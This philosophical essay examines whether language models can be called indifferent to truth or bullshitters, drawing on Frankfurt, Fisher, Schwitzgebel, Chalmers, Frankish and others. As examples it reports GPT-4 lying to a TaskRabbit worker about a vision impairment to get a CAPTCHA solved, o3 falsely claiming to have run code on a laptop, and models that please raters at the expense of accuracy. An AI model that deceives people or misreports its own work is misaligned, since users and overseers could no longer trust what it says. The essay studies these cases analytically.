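Fisher's definition of bullshitting is more substantial, because it concerns how an answer is produced. It is a functional reading, on which a mental word names a feature of the process that produces the outputs. Fisher asks whether a language model has a verification procedure that constrains its outputs, rather than asking about a speaker's attitude to truth, as Frankfurt does. She defines mindless bullshitting as making a claim, true or false, in reply to a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing whether it is true.

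A missing check can explain a wrong answer. It is a fact about the machinery and not just a pattern in the answers, so engineers can add a check and see whether the pattern changes. Fisher describes several places to add one. Software could hold back a finished answer, compare it with material online, and remove or flag anything that looks anomalous. Earlier in the process, it could recognise a factual question and pass it to a program that does not generate text freely. Her example is a plug-in that linked ChatGPT to Wolfram|Alpha, a system that computes answers from stored data. ChatGPT reworded the user's question, Wolfram|Alpha calculated, say, the distance between two cities from their coordinates, and ChatGPT included the result in its reply. Fisher thinks that ChatGPT was not bullshitting when it did this.

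A model can bullshit in Fisher's sense even when its answers depend on the facts. Suppose ChatGPT replies, without checking, that the capital of France is Paris. By her definition, this is mindless bullshitting. Yet the answer plausibly depends on the facts, because if Lyon were the capital, people would have written "Lyon" in the texts that OpenAI trained the model on.

According to Fisher, a model can also avoid bullshitting without giving true outputs or having good sources, just as people who sincerely repeat what they learned from poor evidence aren't bullshitters. She suggests that even a model that assessed its answers and released only the false ones would be doing something like lying rather than bullshitting.

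This seems to make it too easy to stop bullshitting. Suppose a developer adds a checker that approves every answer. Fisher requires "an attempt at verification", and we would hardly call this one. But software doesn't attempt things the way a person does, so to decide which checkers count, we must either ask what their builders meant them to do or set a minimum for how much their verdicts depend on the facts. The first option makes whether a chatbot bullshits depend partly on its builders' intentions. The second avoids that but brings back the dependence on facts that her definition had set aside.

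Fisher's John Major test of 2023 illustrates how hard it is to tell from the outside whether a model checks its answers. ChatGPT first described Major's fall into a pond and later denied any record of it. Although this change suggested that it had begun to check its answers, Fisher notes in a footnote that it seems not to have, since other users could still get false accounts from the same or similar prompts. Even a steady denial would not have shown that it was checking. A model might learn in training to answer odd-sounding questions with "there is no record of that" without consulting any record, and its denial would then be mindless bullshitting even if it was accurate. The episode concerns one product and tells us little about chatbots that search the web.

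Fisher leaves open whether people and models bullshit in the same sense or whether the word is a metaphor when we apply it to models. She expects the answer to depend on which way of speaking explains more. If the danger of bullshitting lies entirely in producing claims without regard for truth, then human and model bullshitting belong in the same category. She also suggests that we might not make the moral judgements about a model that we would make about a person.

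### Lie* and care*

Another way to deflate a mental word is to keep it but mark it as special. In *Are LLMs Natural Born Bullshitters?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Anand Jayprakash Vaidya writes thinking*, asserting*, understanding* and knowing*. For him, the ordinary words require knowledge of meaning, and the asterisk removes that requirement.

Vaidya responds to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by looking up symbols in a table. Many people judge that neither the person nor the whole arrangement understands Chinese. Vaidya replies that machines may still have mental states of a different kind. Similarly, we say that a car runs even though it is not an animal.

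Vaidya's example of lying* comes from a report that OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Vaidya describes this as intentionally* engaging in a lie*. Lying* seems to require some counterpart of an intention, because without one it would be hard to tell a lie* from a mistake.

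He ends by suggesting that models may have a basic disposition to bullshit because they only think*, and only care* about truth. Unlike the pleonastic reading, this offers an explanation. But he doesn't define care* separately, and it isn't clear how to construct it from the other definitions. We have some idea of what is left when we subtract knowledge of meaning from understanding, but caring doesn't require that knowledge. A dog can care about its puppies without knowing what any word means. When we say that a car runs, we can open the bonnet and see what a running engine does, but we don't know what to look for when we say that a model cares*.

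Vaidya also proposes that a coherence theory of truth most likely suits a language model best, with truth for the model being whatever fits its training data. If so, a model that predicts its training data well would seem to care* about truth a great deal, so it is odd to call the model a natural-born bullshitter.

### Belief*

Schwitzgebel gives a much fuller definition of belief*, also with an asterisk, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. He holds that what someone believes depends on how she is disposed to act, reason and feel, not on the mechanism that produces those dispositions. Believing that plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and so on. He compares beliefs to personality traits, since anyone with an extravert's dispositions is an extravert, whatever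 her brain is like.

Belief* is belief without the conscious feelings. A language model believes* a claim P if

- it consistently gives P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about it directly;
- it frequently does so when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies P or its obvious consequences, and rarely professes ignorance of them;
- it commonly draws the straightforward conclusions from P and its other beliefs*, where they matter to what it is about to write;
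- all this stays fairly stable unless new evidence against P turns up.

DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays for Kalai in three attempts, so on that evidence it did not believe* any of them. Schwitzgebel found similar inconsistencies. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then correctly answered cobalt later in the same reply. ChatGPT 4.5 gave inconsistent answers about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. Schwitzgebel concluded that these models had no beliefs* on such matters, though they might well believe* that Paris is the capital of France. Newer models have since replaced both models and would need separate tests.

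Belief* can explain behaviour the way fragility explains why a glass broke. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that left some pills in a drawer. Somebody has since moved them, but the robot rolls to the drawer because it believes* that the pills are there. This explanation adds something to a description of the movement, because it also leads us to expect that the robot will tell people the pills are there, and that it will start searching or call for help when it finds the drawer empty.

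So whether an ascription is pleonastic depends on what we have already granted. Ascribing the belief* gives us new predictions if we have seen only one of the robot's movements, but none if we already know what it would do in every situation. Similarly, someone who has read three of the chatbot's answers and calls it indifferent, meaning that none of its answers depend on the facts, is making a claim about the unread answers that could be false. The word becomes pleonastic only once we have accepted that none of the answers depend on the facts.

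We can also use belief* to adapt Stokke and Fallis's test of whether a speaker would say the same thing even if she disbelieved it. We might call a model indifferent* if it would give an answer whether or not it believed* it, though Schwitzgebel does not propose this himself. The wrong birthdays seem to fit, since DeepSeek-V3 gave dates that it did not believe*.

A model that states what it *dis*believes* is harder to find, because answering a direct question with P is itself a sign of believing* P. The model's direct answers would have to conflict with the rest of its behaviour. For example, it might assure a user that a program works and then write its next code to work around a bug in that program.

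A weaker analogue of recklessness is also possible. Suppose a model, when asked, reliably warns that mixing bleach and ammonia produces poisonous gas, but then recommends the mixture in a cleaning tip. It has recommended something it believes* is dangerous. It is harder to say whether believing* this amounts to being aware of the risk.

### Quasi-desires

A speaker who cares about truth also wants to be right, and belief* does not cover wanting. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers defines terms that cover both belief and desire. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour, on an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something with the belief. Quasi-desires work the same way. Interpretivist philosophers hold that this is what real beliefs are, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and leaves open whether models have real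 beliefs. He thinks that quasi-beliefs can still help explain behaviour. If a model quasi-desires to do the most helpful thing it can, and quasi-believes that a certain solution is the most helpful, then other things being equal it will give that solution.

This allows a thin version of the attitude reading, though Chalmers's definitions concern belief and desire rather than indifference. We could call a model quasi-indifferent to truth if the best interpretation of its behaviour gives it some other aim, such as pleasing the user, and no desire to be right except where that serves the aim. Its behaviour would have to be fairly orderly, because no aim would make sense of random answers. If its aim is to please the user, its answers should change when the user's opinions change, but not when only the facts do.

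Models are hard to interpret because most of their behaviour can be read in several ways. If a model gives a wrong birthday, we could interpret it as wanting to please and not minding being wrong, or as wanting to be right but having bad information, like the clerk with the false register. One answer isn't enough to decide between these interpretations, but more tests can help. Chalmers considers the objection that models are too unstable to interpret at all. He replies that a core of consistent behaviour is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, though he accepts that in some areas a model may be too inconsistent to have any.

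The prefix is also easy to misuse. The term "quasi-belief" leaves open whether a model has real beliefs, so saying that models have *only* quasi-beliefs is a further claim that needs its own argument.

### Talk within a pretence

Fictionalists can keep the ordinary meaning of the words without claiming that the sentences are literally true. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) is the best-known proposal of this kind. Fisher cites it for the view that chatbots' outputs are not meaningful in the sense she relies on. If that is right, people who discuss what a chatbot said are taking part in a useful pretence, and "it doesn't care whether that's true" can be part of that pretence.

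Very little follows outside the fiction. On what Sainsbury calls an austere view of fiction, "fictional" works much like "alleged", and saying that there is a fictional detective means only that there is a story with a detective in it. Just as an alleged murderer may not be a murderer, a fictionally indifferent chatbot need not be indifferent. On Schiffer's more robust view, a novelist who pretends to use a name creates a fictional entity as real as a number. But he takes fictional entities to be pleonastic, so even if the Assistant exists in this sense, we can't use its existence to explain why the network produced one word and not another.

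Iago's malice explains what he does within *Othello*, but outside the play, the explanation is that Shakespeare wrote it that way. If a network generates text to fit a character, as Marks and colleagues believe, then knowing the character will help us predict the text. But that would be a discovery about networks, since people could also adopt a pretence that fit a chatbot's behaviour badly and did not help them predict it.

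### What each reading allows

The table shows what a person is committed to when they call a language model indifferent to truth in each of these senses. The rows for belief* and quasi-desires use the adaptations suggested above.

| Reading | What it requires | What it predicts | What it licenses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleonastic | Truth does not govern the model's statements | Nothing beyond what that fact already predicts | A shorter way to state the fact, but no explanation of it and no blame |
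| Mindless bullshitting | The model answers factual questions without assessing its answers for truth | Fewer errors if engineers add a check that works | Criticism of the design, without moral judgement of the model |
| Care* | Unclear, because care* has no definition of its own | Unclear | A reminder that any caring the model does may differ from ours |
| Belief* | The model would give an answer whether or not it believed* it | Answers that vary between attempts or conflict with its other outputs | Caution about taking an answer as a guide to what the model will do next |
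| Quasi-desires | Orderly behaviour that makes sense in terms of some aim other than being right | Answers that shift with whatever serves that aim | Explanation by quasi-aims, with the question of real attitudes left open |
| Fictionalism | A pretence in which the chatbot is a speaker who does not care | Nothing about the network, unless its outputs fit the character | Remarks within the pretence only |

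## Can a language model have the beliefs and aims that the richer readings require?

People who call a chatbot a bullshitter usually mean something richer than the thinnest readings. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether she needs a visa for Vietnam, and it wrongly tells her she doesn't.

On the attitude reading, the chatbot was indifferent only if it could take a stance on whether its answer was true. It needs a belief or estimate about the visa rules, or at least the ability to form one. It also needs an aim, such as pleasing her, that led it to give the answer whether or not it was true. Hard bullshit also requires the chatbot to intend her to think that it is trying to get the answer right. To be reckless, the chatbot must have some idea that the airline could refuse to let her board and answer as it does anyway, but it doesn't need any view about what she will think of it.

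Whether a chatbot can meet these requirements depends on what beliefs and aims are, and philosophers of mind have several theories about that.

### Three theories of wanting to be right

| Theory | What it takes to have a belief or an aim | What not caring about truth would be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representationalism | An inner state that stands for something and plays the right part in producing behaviour | The system has inner states that track whether its statements are true, but none of its aims leads it to use them to get its statements right |
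| Dispositionalism | A tendency to act in ways that suit the belief or aim | The system tends to pursue something else, and doesn't check or correct its answers unless that helps |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that an observer can best explain by supposing the belief or aim | The best interpretation gives the system other aims and no desire to be right for its own sake |

These theories can disagree about the same chatbot. If its network contains an accurate record of the visa rules but its answers are wrong, a representationalist might say that it knows the rules and doesn't care. An interpretationist who sees only the wrong answers might say that it is badly informed.

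Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that language models have inner representations. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7% of the time.

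A probe might find information that the network doesn't use. So the researchers edited the network's internal activity to represent a different board, and its predicted moves changed accordingly. In another test, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The network played those games just as well. Some researchers now think it chooses moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles, but even those rules use the position on the board.

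A network trained only to continue text can therefore represent what the text is about. That isn't enough for indifference to truth, because representing the state of a board is different from representing whether one's own statement is true. A representationalist might also require the network to mark claims as true or false and to use those marks when producing text. Goldstein and Levinstein note that researchers disagree about whether any experiment has found such marks.

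Representations alone do not amount to aims either. Nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that language models have them inconclusive. Coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing and running software, can divide a large task into parts, write the code, run tests and revise their plans when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to meet the user's specification. But the user sets its goal, and each session starts without memories of earlier ones. Its behaviour also comes from several sources, including pre-training, post-training, hidden instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority among them.

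The point about goals that come from the user seems fairly weak, because a translator takes her goals from her clients and can still want very much to get a contract right. Goldstein and Levinstein worry more about instability, because slightly rewording a request can make a model behave very differently. If rewording a request changes what a model pursues, it is hard to say that the model wants anything in particular.

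They suggest two replies, which have different consequences for truth. One is that every conversation produces a separate agent, so one agent wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Indifference to truth would then also belong to the agent in a single conversation, and "ChatGPT is indifferent to truth" would be a generalisation about these agents, like "the pupils at this school don't care about homework".

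The other reply is that the model has a single aim in all the conversations, such as pleasing the user. Its answers vary because different things please different people, and it often doesn't believe what it says. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that on this view varying answers are evidence of lying, but they could equally be evidence of indifference. A model that tells the traveller what she hopes to hear may be hiding the truth from her or paying no attention to it. To find out which, we would have to know whether its answer depends on what it believes about visas.

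### Two ways of explaining minds away

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for beliefs and aims in language models at all. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street examine two general strategies for showing that language models have no mental states.

The robustness strategy starts from uneven performance. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's, the tutor will suspect that she has memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model solves a problem but fails on a reworded version, we have less reason to think that it understood the original.

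Grzankowski and his co-authors accept that such failures can count as evidence, but point out that a real ability doesn't always show. Language models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters. This is more like a problem with eyesight than with reasoning. People also make strange mistakes on questions they could easily answer. Many reply "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle whose answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, giving the same answer even in a version where the mother died.

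Someone who answers "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark is responding to a familiar pattern, not showing indifference to who built the Ark. A silly mistake is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't care about truth, or that it has no beliefs. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call the inference from poor performance to a missing capacity the Performance–Existence Fallacy. They observe that children make things up and give irrelevant answers, but nobody concludes that children have no minds.

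The etiological strategy appeals to where a model's behaviour comes from. Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave a well-known example in 2021, which *Deflating Deflationism* quotes. They argued that a language model has no intention to communicate and no picture of the world or of what its reader is thinking, because its training never involved conveying thoughts to anyone. If they are right, a language model can't produce hard bullshit, since nothing can intend to mislead a reader without some idea of what the reader thinks.

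This denial is hard to defend because it requires proving a negative. A network might learn to represent people's states of mind because doing so helps it predict what they will write. RLHF could also encourage this, since it rewards answers according to an estimate of what people prefer. Othello-GPT counts against the general argument, because it came to represent a board without ever being shown one.

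A milder argument is that we don't need mental states to explain what a model does, because it only predicts the next word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy. This argument leaves out post-training, and the objective that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does. *Deflating Deflationism* adds that both explanations can be correct, just as we can explain why someone reached for a glass by her thirst or by her neurons. "It predicts the next word" also fits any output, so it doesn't help us predict a particular one.

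This last reply works less well when the explanation from training is more specific. If developers rewarded answers that people liked, we would expect a chatbot to tell the traveller what she hopes to hear. We would expect much the same if the chatbot wanted to please her, so a sceptic can fairly ask what the want adds to the explanation. One answer is that training may have made the chatbot want to please her, as upbringing may make a child want to please guests. But to show that the chatbot has this want as well as a history of rewards, we would need to see it pursue the same end by new means, in situations unlike those in its training.

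### Which side of the line indifference falls on

Grzankowski, Keeling, Shevlin and Street find neither strategy decisive and recommend what they call modest inflationism, the cautious view mentioned earlier. On this view, the way people ordinarily talk gives us some reason to attribute undemanding mental states to language models.

Their main examples are belief and desire. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, a belief is an inner state with a content, such as "visitors need a visa", and the effects we expect of beliefs. More demanding states, such as consciousness, rational deliberation, imaginative creativity and moral agency, tend to require many capacities working closely together.

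One might object that this makes the view trivial, because if "belief" just means whatever satisfies Fodor's conditions, any model that satisfies them has beliefs. They answer that Fodor's conditions aren't arbitrary. Even if human belief involves more, the conditions pick out a simpler kind of mental state, which they call F-belief. To attribute an F-belief to a model is therefore to claim that it has a real state of this kind, whereas a pleonastic attribution just renames its behaviour. But they propose only as a working hypothesis that language models sometimes have such states.

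They don't place indifference on either side of their line, and it could belong on both. Suppose a chatbot has F-beliefs about visas and a similarly simple desire to please, but no desire to be right. None of this is demanding. But the juror who is indifferent to the verdict has considered acquittal and conviction and found that neither matters to her. If indifference requires that kind of consideration, it involves deliberation, which is demanding. If calling someone indifferent is also a reproach, indifference seems to require moral agency too.

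So one can consistently hold that a chatbot doesn't care about truth, in roughly the sense that a cat doesn't care about money, and deny that it is a bullshitter of the kind people despise. The awareness of risk that recklessness requires could likewise be either an F-belief that the traveller may miss her flight or a conscious recognition of the danger. Hard bullshit requires a belief about what somebody else believes, which is more complicated but not obviously a more demanding kind of state.

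Ordinary talk about chatbots is also weaker evidence of indifference than of belief. A user who says "it thinks I'm in Spain" attributes a belief to the chatbot. But a user who says "it doesn't care" may be denying that it has any attitude at all, so such remarks are weak evidence that chatbots are indifferent, even if people make them readily.

### A player with one desire

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) attributes many beliefs to chatbots but only one basic desire. He deliberately uses a generous theory, Daniel Dennett's version of interpretationism. Dennett distinguishes several ways of predicting what something will do. We can use the laws of physics, or assume that it will work as its designer intended. We can also take what he calls the intentional stance, where we suppose that it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation and predict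 that it will act rationally on them.

Someone playing against a chess computer can't predict its moves from its circuits, but she can predict them quite well by supposing that it wants to take her bishop. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. He holds that a system really does have beliefs and desires if attributing them to it gives us a lot of predictive power that we can't practically get another way. He adds that we shouldn't attribute richer ones than prediction requires. A thermostat may count as wanting to keep things in a certain state, but not as having beliefs about rooms and boilers.

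Frankish tried this out on ChatGPT 3.5 by asking about the wedding of the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It told him that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that he was not in Rome that day, and that someone called Sally, whose favourite author was Balzac, should go to Berdychiv if she wanted to see where he married. Frankish thinks that only someone who credited ChatGPT with the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv could have predicted these answers. (In another trial it said Paris, which makes the belief look less secure.)

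Frankish describes language models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". The only desire he attributes to them is to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must reply in a way that people would find cooperative, so its replies should be informative, relevant, clear, and true or well supported. He sees no reason to add a desire to inform, advise or warn anyone, because language models have no needs that communication would serve.

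If Frankish is right, the chatbot isn't completely indifferent to truth, because giving a true answer about visas is part of playing the game well, just as making legal moves is part of playing chess. But it doesn't want the traveller to know the truth or to reach Hanoi. Its interest in truth also depends on the game, since a user who asks for a story suspends the rule that answers should be true. On this view, the chatbot doesn't produce hard bullshit, because that requires wanting to mislead the audience, and the chatbot wants nothing from its audience.

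Frankish's argument from needs seems incomplete, because he allows a chess computer a desire to play chess even though it has no needs either. He also says that people have more desires than chatbots because what people say is connected to everything else they do. This is now partly true of coding agents, which do more than converse. If an agent fixes a bug and reruns the tests, we may predict its next step better by supposing that it wants the program to work than by supposing that it wants to give a suitable reply. By Frankish's own standard, that would justify attributing this additional desire to the agent.

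Cappelen and Dever go much further, holding that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive and linguistic agent that aims at truth. If they are right, calling it indifferent to truth is coherent but false. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when somebody asks it for the capital of France, rather than testing it against a theory of belief. In Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, the argument is that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

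It is less clear that this method favours concern for truth over indifference. A user who has watched a chatbot invent three references may say that it plainly doesn't care whether they exist. This seems to be the same kind of everyday observation as saying that it understood her question. To decide between conflicting observations, we need an account of what caring about truth involves.

### Built to sound human

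Hicks, Humphries and Slater suggest that ChatGPT may be a hard bullshitter. They think it intends, in a robust though perhaps not literal sense, to deceive people about what it is up to. One of their arguments starts from the claim that ChatGPT's main function is to imitate human speech, and that its developers refined it by something like artificial selection. Some philosophers explain what mental states are about in terms of what selection favoured. If ChatGPT has intentions of this sort, they argue, it intends to pass for a normal conversation partner.

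However, a system can be built to sound human without being built to mislead. A satnav speaks in a human voice because drivers find it easy to follow, and no driver takes it for a person. A stick insect's appearance does have the function of misleading, because looking like a twig helped its ancestors by fooling birds. To show that ChatGPT has this function, we would have to show that selection favoured its humanlike answers because they misled somebody, and not because they were pleasant to read. This may be true of its confident tone, if raters preferred answers that sounded well informed to answers that admitted to guessing. But even then, having the function of misleading doesn't require an intention to mislead. The stick insect doesn't intend to fool anyone, and it can't change its approach if a bird sees through the disguise.

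The argument also leaves unclear what the deception is. Hicks, Humphries and Slater say that ChatGPT tries to make people think they are reading the words of a being with intentions and beliefs. But if it intends this, it has an intention, and people who think so are right. Any deception would then have to be about which aims it has, for example if it seems to be trying to inform people but is really trying to sound good.

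Selection also favours traits other than humanlike speech. Millière and Buckner describe post-training that favours helpful, honest and harmless answers. Goldstein and Levinstein use the same general theory of selection to argue that training gives networks inner states whose function is to represent the world. If selection can give ChatGPT an intention to seem human, it can presumably also give it an aim of being right, to the extent that training rewarded being right.

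Hicks, Humphries and Slater also appeal to Dennett's intentional stance. They say we will predict ChatGPT's behavior badly if we suppose it wants to convey the truth, and better if we suppose it has the intentions of a hard bullshitter. The two suppositions lead to the same predictions when the true answer is also the most convincing one, but to different predictions when the user can't check the answer or won't like it.

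The traveller might tell a chatbot that she has already packed. If it looks up the embassy's rules and tells her she can't go without a visa, it behaves as if it wanted to be right, but if it falsely claims to have looked them up, it behaves as if it wanted to seem right. Real systems have done both. Coding agents run tests and correct their work, while OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on a laptop it didn't have.

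If a system has search and testing tools, we can probably now predict its behaviour a good deal better by assuming that it aims to be accurate than by assuming that it aims to sound human, since a system that aimed only to sound human would have little reason to run a test. Assuming that it aims to give answers people rate highly may work better still, because raters reward truth only when they can recognise it. Experiments are needed to show how often current models follow the facts when accuracy and high ratings conflict. The answer could change from one model to the next, so applying the stance to ChatGPT can't settle the question permanently.

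Dennett's advice not to attribute more than we need also counts against attributing hard bullshit to chatbots. A chatbot could want to be right, to sound human or to earn high ratings without having any view about what the user thinks its aims are. We would have reason to attribute such a view if, say, a chatbot admitted to its developers that it was guessing about visas but hid this from the traveller, and did the same on many other subjects.

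### Whose attitude would it be?

If something has these attitudes, we still have to say what it is. The candidates Frankish considers are the model as a general type, a copy of it running on a server, and a single chat session. He sets aside the type because abstract things don't cause anything, and for his purposes he assumes that the running copy has the beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein tend to ask whether the underlying network has representations and whether the chatbot that developers build on it performs actions.

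In a 2023 article, *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and colleagues suggested thinking of chatbots as playing roles. If so, we can ask about the attitudes of the character as well as those of whatever plays it. A new prompt can call for a new character, whose attitudes can differ from the previous one's without either character being inconsistent. This might explain some of the instability that troubles Goldstein and Levinstein, who cite the article.

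A character's attitudes need not belong to whatever produces the character, just as Iago's malice need not be Shakespeare's. If someone asks a chatbot to play a timeshare salesman who pretends to give impartial advice, the salesman is a hard bullshitter, but the network needn't want to sell anything.

The richer readings are hard to apply here because they need the belief and the aim to belong to the same thing. Suppose the network has an inner state that tracks the fact that the traveller needs a visa, but the Assistant, the character it plays, sincerely tells her she doesn't. Saying "it knew, and it didn't care" would combine the network's knowledge with the character's answer. Similarly, we don't call a fictional inspector who arrests the wrong man indifferent to justice just because the novelist knows who the murderer is.

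The novelist has aims of her own, and she may have decided that the inspector should get it wrong. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a network has comparable aims. The difficulty is smaller when the character has the information. If the Assistant writes in its reasoning that the traveller needs a visa, but tells her to go ahead without one, we can at least attribute both the belief and the answer to the Assistant.

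## Can anything be indifferent or reckless without feelings?

A chatbot could store the visa rules and aim to please the traveller without feeling anything. But when people care about something, they usually have feelings about it. A translator who cares about getting a contract right is uneasy about a doubtful clause and relieved when a colleague confirms it. If caring consists of such feelings, a machine that has none can't care about truth. Whether it could be indifferent to truth is less obvious, since an indifferent person is someone who lacks a feeling.

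### Two views of caring

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska holds that caring about something consists largely of emotional dispositions. Someone who cares about her garden tends to be pleased when it thrives, worried when frost threatens it and angry with anyone who tramples it. In *Caring and Internality* (2007), Jaworska points out that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care about things, and argues that caring therefore doesn't require reflecting on one's own motives.

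She is arguing against Frankfurt, who had a theory of caring as well as a theory of bullshit. In "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982), he says that someone who cares about a thing guides his conduct by it and stands to lose if it is harmed. Frankfurt later explained caring in terms of desires. Someone who cares about a thing wants it and also wants to go on wanting it, so he would resist if the desire began to fade, but a man with a passing wish for ice cream doesn't mind if the wish goes away.

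Suppose a newspaper's fact-checker no longer feels anything about errors, but still checks every name and date because she has resolved to keep the paper accurate. On Frankfurt's view she still cares about accuracy, while on Jaworska's she may be conscientious but has stopped caring. Jaworska's view also implies that a small child who cries because her drawing of a horse looks wrong cares about getting it right, even if she has never thought about which desires she wants to have.

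If caring is emotional, something with no emotions cares about nothing, but that alone makes it indifferent only in the way a rock is. To be indifferent in a richer sense than that, it would have to be capable of emotions but have none about truth. If caring instead depends on the will, something without feelings could be indifferent to truth by committing itself to another aim and giving truth no weight.

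A language model can write that it wants to remain accurate, but Frankfurt would also require the commitment to guide what the model does. For example, a model might keep checking its sources during a long task even when the user tells it not to bother. However, its developers maintain its priorities between conversations, so it is unclear whether the commitment is the model's own.

Recklessness seems to depend less on feeling than indifference does, because it requires awareness of a danger but not fear of it. A mountaineer who is never afraid can still be reckless if he leads his party across a snow bridge that he knows may collapse.

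### People who feel little for others

*Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes psychopathy as a continuum of traits, including superficial charm, impulsivity, pathological lying and a profound lack of empathy, remorse or guilt. We readily call people with these traits indifferent to others. But philosophers disagree about whether such people deserve blame, and part of that dispute resembles the one about whether a lack of concern amounts to indifference.

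Dana Nelkin argues that lacking respect for someone is quite different from disrespecting them. Philosophers in this debate usually imagine an idealised psychopath who reasons well but can't see another person's pain as a reason not to hurt them. Nelkin thinks this psychopath lacks respect for his victims but shows neither the contempt nor the cruelty that would make him blameworthy. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, replies that a psychopath can weigh reasons and judge that his victim's pain is no reason to stop. The victim can reasonably resent that judgement, even if the psychopath lacks the moral concepts to express it.

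Gary Watson takes a middle position. He thinks psychopaths really are cruel, because they can endorse the pain they cause, but that we can't hold them accountable, because they are incapable of the mutual recognition that moral demands presuppose. In *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, Baxter says that David Shoemaker excuses them because they can't be motivated to comply with the relevant reasons. Levy (2014) argues in *Psychopaths and blame* that they deserve much less blame than other offenders because they don't fully understand what a person is. On his view, a psychopath can intend a harm, and his victim may be a person, but his act expresses at most what ours would if we harmed an animal.

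Watson also imagines a simple creature, Psychlops, which can judge only that certain things taste good and that certain actions will get it something tasty. If Psychlops eats someone, it acts as though the death doesn't matter, but Watson thinks it is too simple to be malicious. Frankish's chatbot, whose only basic desire is to play the chat game, has motives almost as narrow as Psychlops's, though it has far more beliefs. Talbert's argument depends on the psychopath's general ability to judge what counts as a reason. It would therefore apply better to a model that reasons "the user won't check this date, so it doesn't matter whether it's right" than to one that only outputs a date.

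Evidence about what psychopaths understand about morality is hard to interpret. In one experiment, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl gave offenders a list of transgressions, told them that half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to identify that half. Those high in psychopathy did as well as the others. Levy objects that the task tested whether they could predict what most people would say, as an anthropologist can describe a culture's morality without sharing it. The same objection applies to a language model that sorts moral rules correctly, since it was trained on what people wrote about them. Similarly, a model may correctly identify which factual errors people consider serious without giving them any weight itself.

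A psychopath can be indifferent to other people because he cares about other things, such as money or status. His feelings for others are also reduced, which is different from having no feelings at all. The comparison therefore shows that a person can be indifferent to something without having feelings about it, but not that something without any feelings can be indifferent. We can also learn little from it about indifference to truth, since even a liar with no feelings for others has to keep track of what is true.

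### Companies

People also call companies indifferent and reckless, though a company, as distinct from its staff, presumably feels nothing. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms a view of its surroundings, has goals and acts on them fairly rationally. One of their reasons is that a group's views can't always be a simple tally of its members' views. Suppose three directors of a chemical firm agree that a valve will leak only if it is corroded and the corrosion is deep enough to matter.

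| | Is the valve corroded? | Would corrosion of this kind go deep enough? | Will the valve leak? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. The board can avoid the contradiction by voting on only the first two questions and accepting the conclusion that follows from the answers. The firm's position is then that the valve will leak, although only one director believes it. If the firm keeps running the plant without a good reason, we can say that it took a risk it had recognised.

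Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, apply a similar idea to emotions. They imagine a company, Acme, that learns it may have polluted a river. Its board accepts that Acme is responsible, and Acme reprimands managers, prepares to clean up the river and becomes more careful. Björnsson and Hess argue that this can be the moral equivalent of guilt even if no employee feels guilty. They say the effects of guilt are what matter for moral agency. Guilt keeps attention on the wrongdoing and leads to repair for its own sake rather than for good publicity.

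One objection is that guilt is supposed to hurt. Björnsson and Hess reply that when a company changes its values, they conflict with its old habits, and that this disruptive conflict, which the company wants to avoid, can serve the same purpose as pain. This isn't entirely convincing, because a merger can also disrupt a company's habits, and we don't think a merger makes up for polluting a river. Shoemaker (2019) argues in *Blameworthy but Unblamable* that companies can produce blameworthy actions but lack the capacities that angry blame requires of its target. He thinks we can accept both claims if we recognise more than one kind of responsibility.

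Björnsson and Hess treat caring in the same way as guilt. They break it into three abilities, which we can adapt from moral concerns to truth. A system that cared about truth would

- recognise when an answer might be wrong;
- respond to that directly, and not only when being right served some other aim;
- examine itself and adjust its priorities when it found that it had not responded well enough.

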